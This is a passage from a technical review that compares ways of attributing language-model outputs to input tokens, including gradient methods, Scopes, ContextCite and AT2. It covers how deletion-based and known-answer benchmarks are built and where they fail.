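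In each of the twelve settings, they compared passage by passage the best Scope with the better of the two baselines, integrated gradients and input × gradient. The best Scope was always Fisher or Temperature Scope, and it significantly outperformed the baseline in 10 settings, by a modest 0.029 to 0.162. The other two settings were both translation. The difference was not significant for Qwen2.5 1.5B, and integrated gradients outperformed the best Scope by 0.145 for Gemma-3 4B.

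Choosing the best Scope on the same passages used for the test gives the Scopes a small advantage, but this does not explain the result, because Fisher Scope alone had a better average than both baselines in 11 of the 12 settings. Temperature Scope was less consistent, and on Gemma-3 4B's translations it was the worst of the gradient methods.

Liu and colleagues suggest that the exception may come from Gemma-3's design, which places five layers with a limited attention window before each layer with full attention. This seems unlikely to be the whole explanation. The windows cover at least 512 tokens, more than most of these passages contain, and the 1-billion-parameter Gemma-3 has the same design but showed the opposite result, with integrated gradients far behind.

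A simpler reason for caution is that the exception depended on what replaced the deleted tokens. When Liu and colleagues repeated the benchmark with the embedding of a padding token in place of zeros, a Scope now had the best average, or tied for it, in all 12 settings. On Gemma-3 4B's translations, Temperature Scope went from last among the gradient methods to first, with −0.48 against −0.42 for integrated gradients.

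Fisher and Temperature Scope do surprisingly well in a test that measures the probability of one particular word, given that neither needs an answer token. Liu and colleagues reason that the tokens that move the whole distribution are also the ones that its likely predictions depend on most. The test may also favor these methods, because deleting a token that the model needs for any sensible prediction lowers the probability of the correct word along with the other words the model expected. A deletion test of why the model chose "Apple" over "Sony" would have to measure the change in log p(Apple) − log p(Sony), which general disruption would affect less.

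### Gradients against methods fitted to deletions

ContextCite (2024) fits a linear model to the effects of random deletions. Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared it with gradient norms on answers and summaries by Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, using up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. They scored whole sentences, and for the gradient baseline they summed the L1 norms of the gradients for each sentence's tokens. With only 32 deletions per response, ContextCite matched or beat the gradient norm on both the top-k drop and the LDS, for every model and dataset. The L2 norm did slightly worse than the L1 norm, and the signed input × gradient score did worse than the gradient norm. In a smaller test with a 70-billion-parameter model, ContextCite also beat the baselines.

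AT2 (Attribution with Attention), from 2025, learns one coefficient for each attention head and scores a token by the weighted sum of the attention it receives. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also learned these coefficients from deletions, but only once per model. They tested AT2 on 400 examples from each of several datasets, with both single tokens and sentences, and it consistently beat the L1 gradient norm on the top-5 drop and the LDS. The same held when they attributed the answers of DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model, to the thoughts it had generated and any context it was given. That test deleted parts of the thoughts without regenerating the rest, so it measured only direct influence.

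ContextCite and AT2 learn from the same kind of random deletions that the LDS uses, which gives them an advantage on that measure. The top-k drop is less closely tied to their training, but gradients performed worse on it too.

| Method | Computation |
|---|---|
| Gradient norm | One forward and one backward pass for each target |
| ContextCite | At least 32 forward passes, which serve every statement in the response |
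| AT2 | Less than half a forward pass for each target, after training that takes 64,000 forward passes |

Training AT2 takes as many forward passes as running ContextCite on 2,000 responses. The time needed to compute a gradient depends on the setup. In the AT2 timings, a backward pass took roughly four times as long as a forward pass. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, the backward pass took 0.027 seconds and the forward pass took 0.069, because they switched off the gradients for the model's parameters. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* reports 0.63 seconds per film review for the gradient norm on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, 6.45 for integrated gradients with 16 steps, and 45.2 for a method that zeroes tokens one at a time.

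Gradients are a reasonable choice for a few quick attributions when no trained AT2 coefficients are available. For a long response with many statements to check, 32 forward passes can take less compute than a backward pass for each statement, and the resulting scores better predict the effect of deleting tokens.

### Tests with known answers

Another kind of test checks, without deleting tokens, whether a method finds the evidence the model should have used. Arras and colleagues built one from about 29,000 natural sentences in which a verb must agree with its subject. Using only sentences the model got right, they attributed the difference between the logits of the singular and plural verb forms to the tokens and checked whether the subject was among the two highest-scoring ones.

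| Method | BERT base | GPT-2 Small | Llama-3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 8% | 28% | 24% |
| Gradient norm | 78% | 59% | 28% |
| Input × gradient | 29% | 26% | 37% |
| LRP with fixed attention weights | 69% | 74% | 69% |
| AttnLRP | 78% | 71% | 88% |
| ALTI-Logit | not tested | 87% | 69% |

ALTI-Logit divides the logit among the tokens while holding attention weights and normalisation fixed, and does not trace contributions back through the MLPs. Gradient norms did as well as AttnLRP on BERT but barely better than chance on Llama. The figure for the 3-billion-parameter Llama was almost the same, at 28%. Arras and colleagues could not explain why the methods rank so differently across model families with mostly similar components.

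On the same Llama-3.2 1B, gradient norms were about five times as good as random scores at choosing tokens to delete. This finding and the agreement test result can both be right, because a method that gives its highest scores to the opening marker and the word just before the prediction may pick tokens whose deletion ruins almost any prediction, yet still miss the subject. Such a method would do well on a deletion test but not on the agreement test.

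Treating the subject as the correct answer assumes that the model relies on it. Llama might partly rely on another word with the right grammatical number, such as "these". But AttnLRP would be unlikely to find the subject in 88% of sentences if the model ignored it, so the low figure for gradient norms probably reflects a real failure of that method.

The labels and the measure also need checking. An earlier version of this kind of benchmark always marked the first subject in a sentence, even if it belonged to a different verb. Arras and colleagues report that correcting this mistake raised ALTI-Logit's score on another measure from about 0.60 to 0.81. They also tried counting a token as correct if it had a positive score inside the subject, or a zero or negative score outside it. On Llama-3.2 1B, random scores got 0.50 on this measure. AttnLRP got only 0.38, because a method can find the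 subject and still give small positive scores to many other words. Gradient norms, which are almost always positive, got 0.13.

The evidence is weaker for long prompts. In *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues hid a made-up password in a long irrelevant text and asked the model for it. They measured the share of the total score that went to the hidden sentence, the instructions and the question. This share fell steeply for the gradient norm and six other methods as the text grew towards 4,000 tokens, and several methods came close to a baseline that scores all tokens equally.

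The relevant tokens' share of the total score can fall without their ranking getting worse. Suppose 100 relevant tokens score 1 each and every irrelevant token scores 0.05. The relevant tokens hold 83% of the total when there are 400 irrelevant tokens and 34% when there are 3,900, but they rank first in both cases. Still, in an example from Zhang and colleagues, AT2 gives noticeable scores to punctuation and common words in the irrelevant text, so it does misplace some credit. A better test would measure how often the password ranks among the top few tokens at each length. The main tests also used only one model, the older LLaMA-2-7B.

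### What replaces a deleted token

Text with deleted tokens is unlike the text that a model trained on, so the probability may fall partly because the input is unfamiliar. The weights in Liu and colleagues' AOPC formula add up to 0.15. Unless they rescaled the result, a value of −1.32 means that the log-probability fell by 8.8 on average, which lowers the probability of the correct word by a factor of more than 6,000. On the same model and dataset, random deletion would lower it by a factor of about six. Losing one clue to a story's last word would rarely lower the probability so much, so the zero vectors probably disrupted the model in other ways too.

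Different ways of deleting tokens have different side effects. Replacing a token with a zero vector or padding keeps the other tokens in their places but inserts something that is not a word. Removing the text, as in ContextCite, leaves a normal string of tokens but moves the later ones closer to the start. The AT2 experiments keep the tokens in the input but mask them so the model can't attend to them.

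Even a clean deletion can change the meaning of the remaining text. ContextCite gives this example: "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Without the second sentence, "He" refers to John instead of Charlie. The measured effect of the deletion then combines the loss of where Charlie lives with the addition of a false claim that John visits San Francisco.

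The choice of replacement can also affect how well a test distinguishes between methods. On Gemma-3 1B's translations, random deletion scored −0.41 with zero vectors and Fisher Scope scored −1.39. With padding, random deletion scored −0.85 and all the gradient methods scored between −1.02 and −1.04. Padding made random deletion so damaging on that model that a good method had little room to stand out. Running a benchmark with two replacements, as Liu and colleagues did, is an easy way to find such cases.

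### Redundant tokens

When two sentences state the same fact, a test that deletes one piece at a time can give the better method a lower score. Suppose deleting either sentence alone changes nothing, deleting both lowers the log-probability by 3, and deleting a weak hint elsewhere lowers it by 0.1. The test then favors Method A, which ranks the hint first and one of the two sentences second, over Method B, which ranks both sentences above the hint.

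| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Top-1 drop | 0.1 | 0 |
| Top-2 drop | 0.1 | 3 |

A is the ranking that single deletions would produce, so no method can beat it at k = 1. B appears useless at k = 1 but produces a clearly larger drop than A at k = 2. This is a reason to report the drop for several values of k, as the ContextCite experiments do with 1, 3 and 5.

Random deletion works well when a fact appears twice. If each sentence is deleted with probability one half, keeping one copy matters when the other is deleted, so a linear model gives each copy half of the full effect. With n copies, each gets 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ of the full effect, or about 0.002 for ten copies, which is too small to detect with 32 deletions. Cohen-Wang and colleagues identify repeated information as a likely point of failure for ContextCite.

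Film reviews may show the same problem in practice. The controlled-information study deleted words from IMDb reviews, 5% at a time, and tracked how often the 8-billion-parameter Llama changed its label. Deleting the words with the largest gradient norms changed the label slightly less often than deleting random words, with averages of 0.168 and 0.177. But when the researchers added words back in order of their scores, the gradient norm beat random order (0.136 against 0.172, where lower is better). A long review contains many words that reveal the writer's opinion, so adding back a few may be enough to restore the label, while deleting a few leaves many others. On yes-or-no questions about short passages, where the evidence is probably less repetitive, the gradient norm beat random order both when words were deleted and when they were added back.

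The same study also ran a version of its tests with attention weights fixed at their values for the original text, so that softmax could not shift attention from a deleted copy of a fact to another copy. This version measures how much each token contributed in the original run, not what the model would do without the token.

### Keeping the same amount of text

Two methods may remove different amounts of text in what looks like the same test. One method's five top-ranked sentences could contain 50 tokens and another's 200. The problem is worse in "soft" tests, which turn the scores into probabilities. In the sufficiency version, a token with a score of 0.8 keeps its embedding with a probability of 0.8 and otherwise becomes a zero vector. A method does well if the kept tokens preserve the output distribution. In the comprehensiveness version, the same token becomes a zero vector with a probability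 of 0.8, and a method does well if the distribution changes a lot.

A method with high scores everywhere keeps more text in the first version and removes more in the second, so it has an advantage in both. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* shows how large the effect can be. On IMDb reviews with Llama, these were the results of the original sufficiency test:

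| Method | Expected tokens kept | Sufficiency (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 |
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 |
| Gradient norm | 21 | 0.087 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 |
| Zeroing tokens one at a time | 8 | 0.032 |

Random scores beat every method but one, mainly because they kept about four times as much text as the gradient methods.

The study fixes this by raising all of a method's scores to a power α, chosen so that their average equals a fixed target π. For example, scores of 0.81, 0.36, 0.09 and 0.04 have an average of 0.325. With α = ½ they become 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, which average 0.5. The ranking of the tokens doesn't change. When π is 0.5, every method keeps half of the tokens on average. The study repeats this for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and reports the area under the resulting curve.

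With this control, random scores dropped to last place in sufficiency, but no method was clearly best. Averaged over five datasets, sufficiency on Llama was 0.500 for the gradient norm and 0.427 for random scores. On Mistral, a 7-billion-parameter model, the figures were 0.467 and 0.365.

The comprehensiveness results were less favourable. On Mistral, the gradient norm scored 0.490, slightly below the 0.499 of random scores. Grad-ELLM had the highest average on both models, but the study had tuned its number of layers on these same measures. Its lead on Llama came from the dataset of yes-or-no questions, where the values are several times larger than elsewhere and so dominate the average. Over the other four datasets, it ranks fourth.

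The curves also showed an advantage over random scores only when the target was above about one half. With less text than that, the words chosen by an attribution method preserved the output no better than random words. The study does not establish whether the models need most of the context or the methods rank the top words incorrectly.

The control equalises only the expected number of deleted tokens. The power also changes the spacing between scores, so a method that ranks tokens well but spaces its scores badly can still do worse than another method. If only the ranking matters, deleting the same number of tokens for each method is a more direct test.

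### Whether token scores can add up

Adding up the scores of several tokens to predict the effect of deleting them assumes that the tokens' individual effects add up to their joint effect. Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2025) prove in *Attention Mechanisms Don’t Learn Additive Models* that transformers are structurally unable to represent the linear and additive models that many attribution methods rely on.

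A simplified case shows the conflict. An additive model gives each token t a fixed weight w(t) and predicts a constant b plus the sum of the weights. For a text that repeats one token n times, the prediction is

b + n × w(t)

If a transformer's input is n copies of one token, and position affects only the attention weights, as in many current models, then the copies have identical value vectors. An attention head's weighted average of these vectors is the same for any n, so every position passes the same vector to the next layer, where the same reasoning applies. The transformer's output is therefore the same for one copy as for a hundred. The additive model can match this only if w(t) is zero for every token, in which case it ignores its input.

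Leemann and colleagues propose a surrogate model, SLALOM, that gives each token a value and an importance, turns the importances into weights with softmax, and takes the weighted average of the values. It can therefore represent how one of two identical tokens makes up for the loss of the other. According to the paper, SLALOM can describe transformers' behaviour much more accurately than competing surrogates, or equally well with a fraction of the computation.

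Additive scores can still be useful, because the theorem rules out only an exact match between the two kinds of model. An attribution for one prompt needs only to approximate the effects of deletions from that prompt, and ContextCite's linear models often do so well. In one example with 98 sentences, two accounted for most of the response, and deleting both changed its log-odds by nearly the sum of the changes from deleting each alone. Most generated statements depended on only a few sentences, which is also why 32 deletions are usually enough. In theory, the number of deletions needed grows in proportion to the number of relevant sentences, but only with the logarithm of the total number of sentences.

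The approximation is weaker for single words. On a set of questions about short passages, ContextCite had a lower LDS with words than with sentences. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that this is because words depend on each other more strongly than sentences do, or because a statement depends on too many words. Gradient methods score individual tokens, which is the harder case. A user can check a particular case by making a few dozen random deletions and computing the LDS of the gradient scores, which takes about as much compute as running ContextCite.

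### Randomising the weights

Sanity checks test whether attribution scores depend on what the model has learned. In 2018 Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the attribution maps before and after. Plain gradient maps changed. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during the backward pass, produced much the same maps until the randomisation reached the lowest layers, even though the networks could no longer classify anything. Such maps mostly trace edges in the image and cannot explain the classifier's decision.

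The equivalent test for a language model computes the rank correlation between token scores from the trained model and those from a copy with random weights. Input × gradient needs this check more than the gradient norm does. If one token's embedding has ten times the norm of another's, its score will tend to be larger in absolute terms whatever the later layers compute, so the ranking may stay similar even when the weights are random.

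Passing the check is weak evidence, because random scores would pass it too. Gradient norms can also fail it while correctly describing each model, because the U-shaped sensitivity that Chowdhury found in Qwen2 exists before training and would make the norms from the trained and untrained models correlate. Dividing each token's score by the average score at its position over many prompts would remove this shared pattern, so correlating the adjusted scores would be a fairer test.
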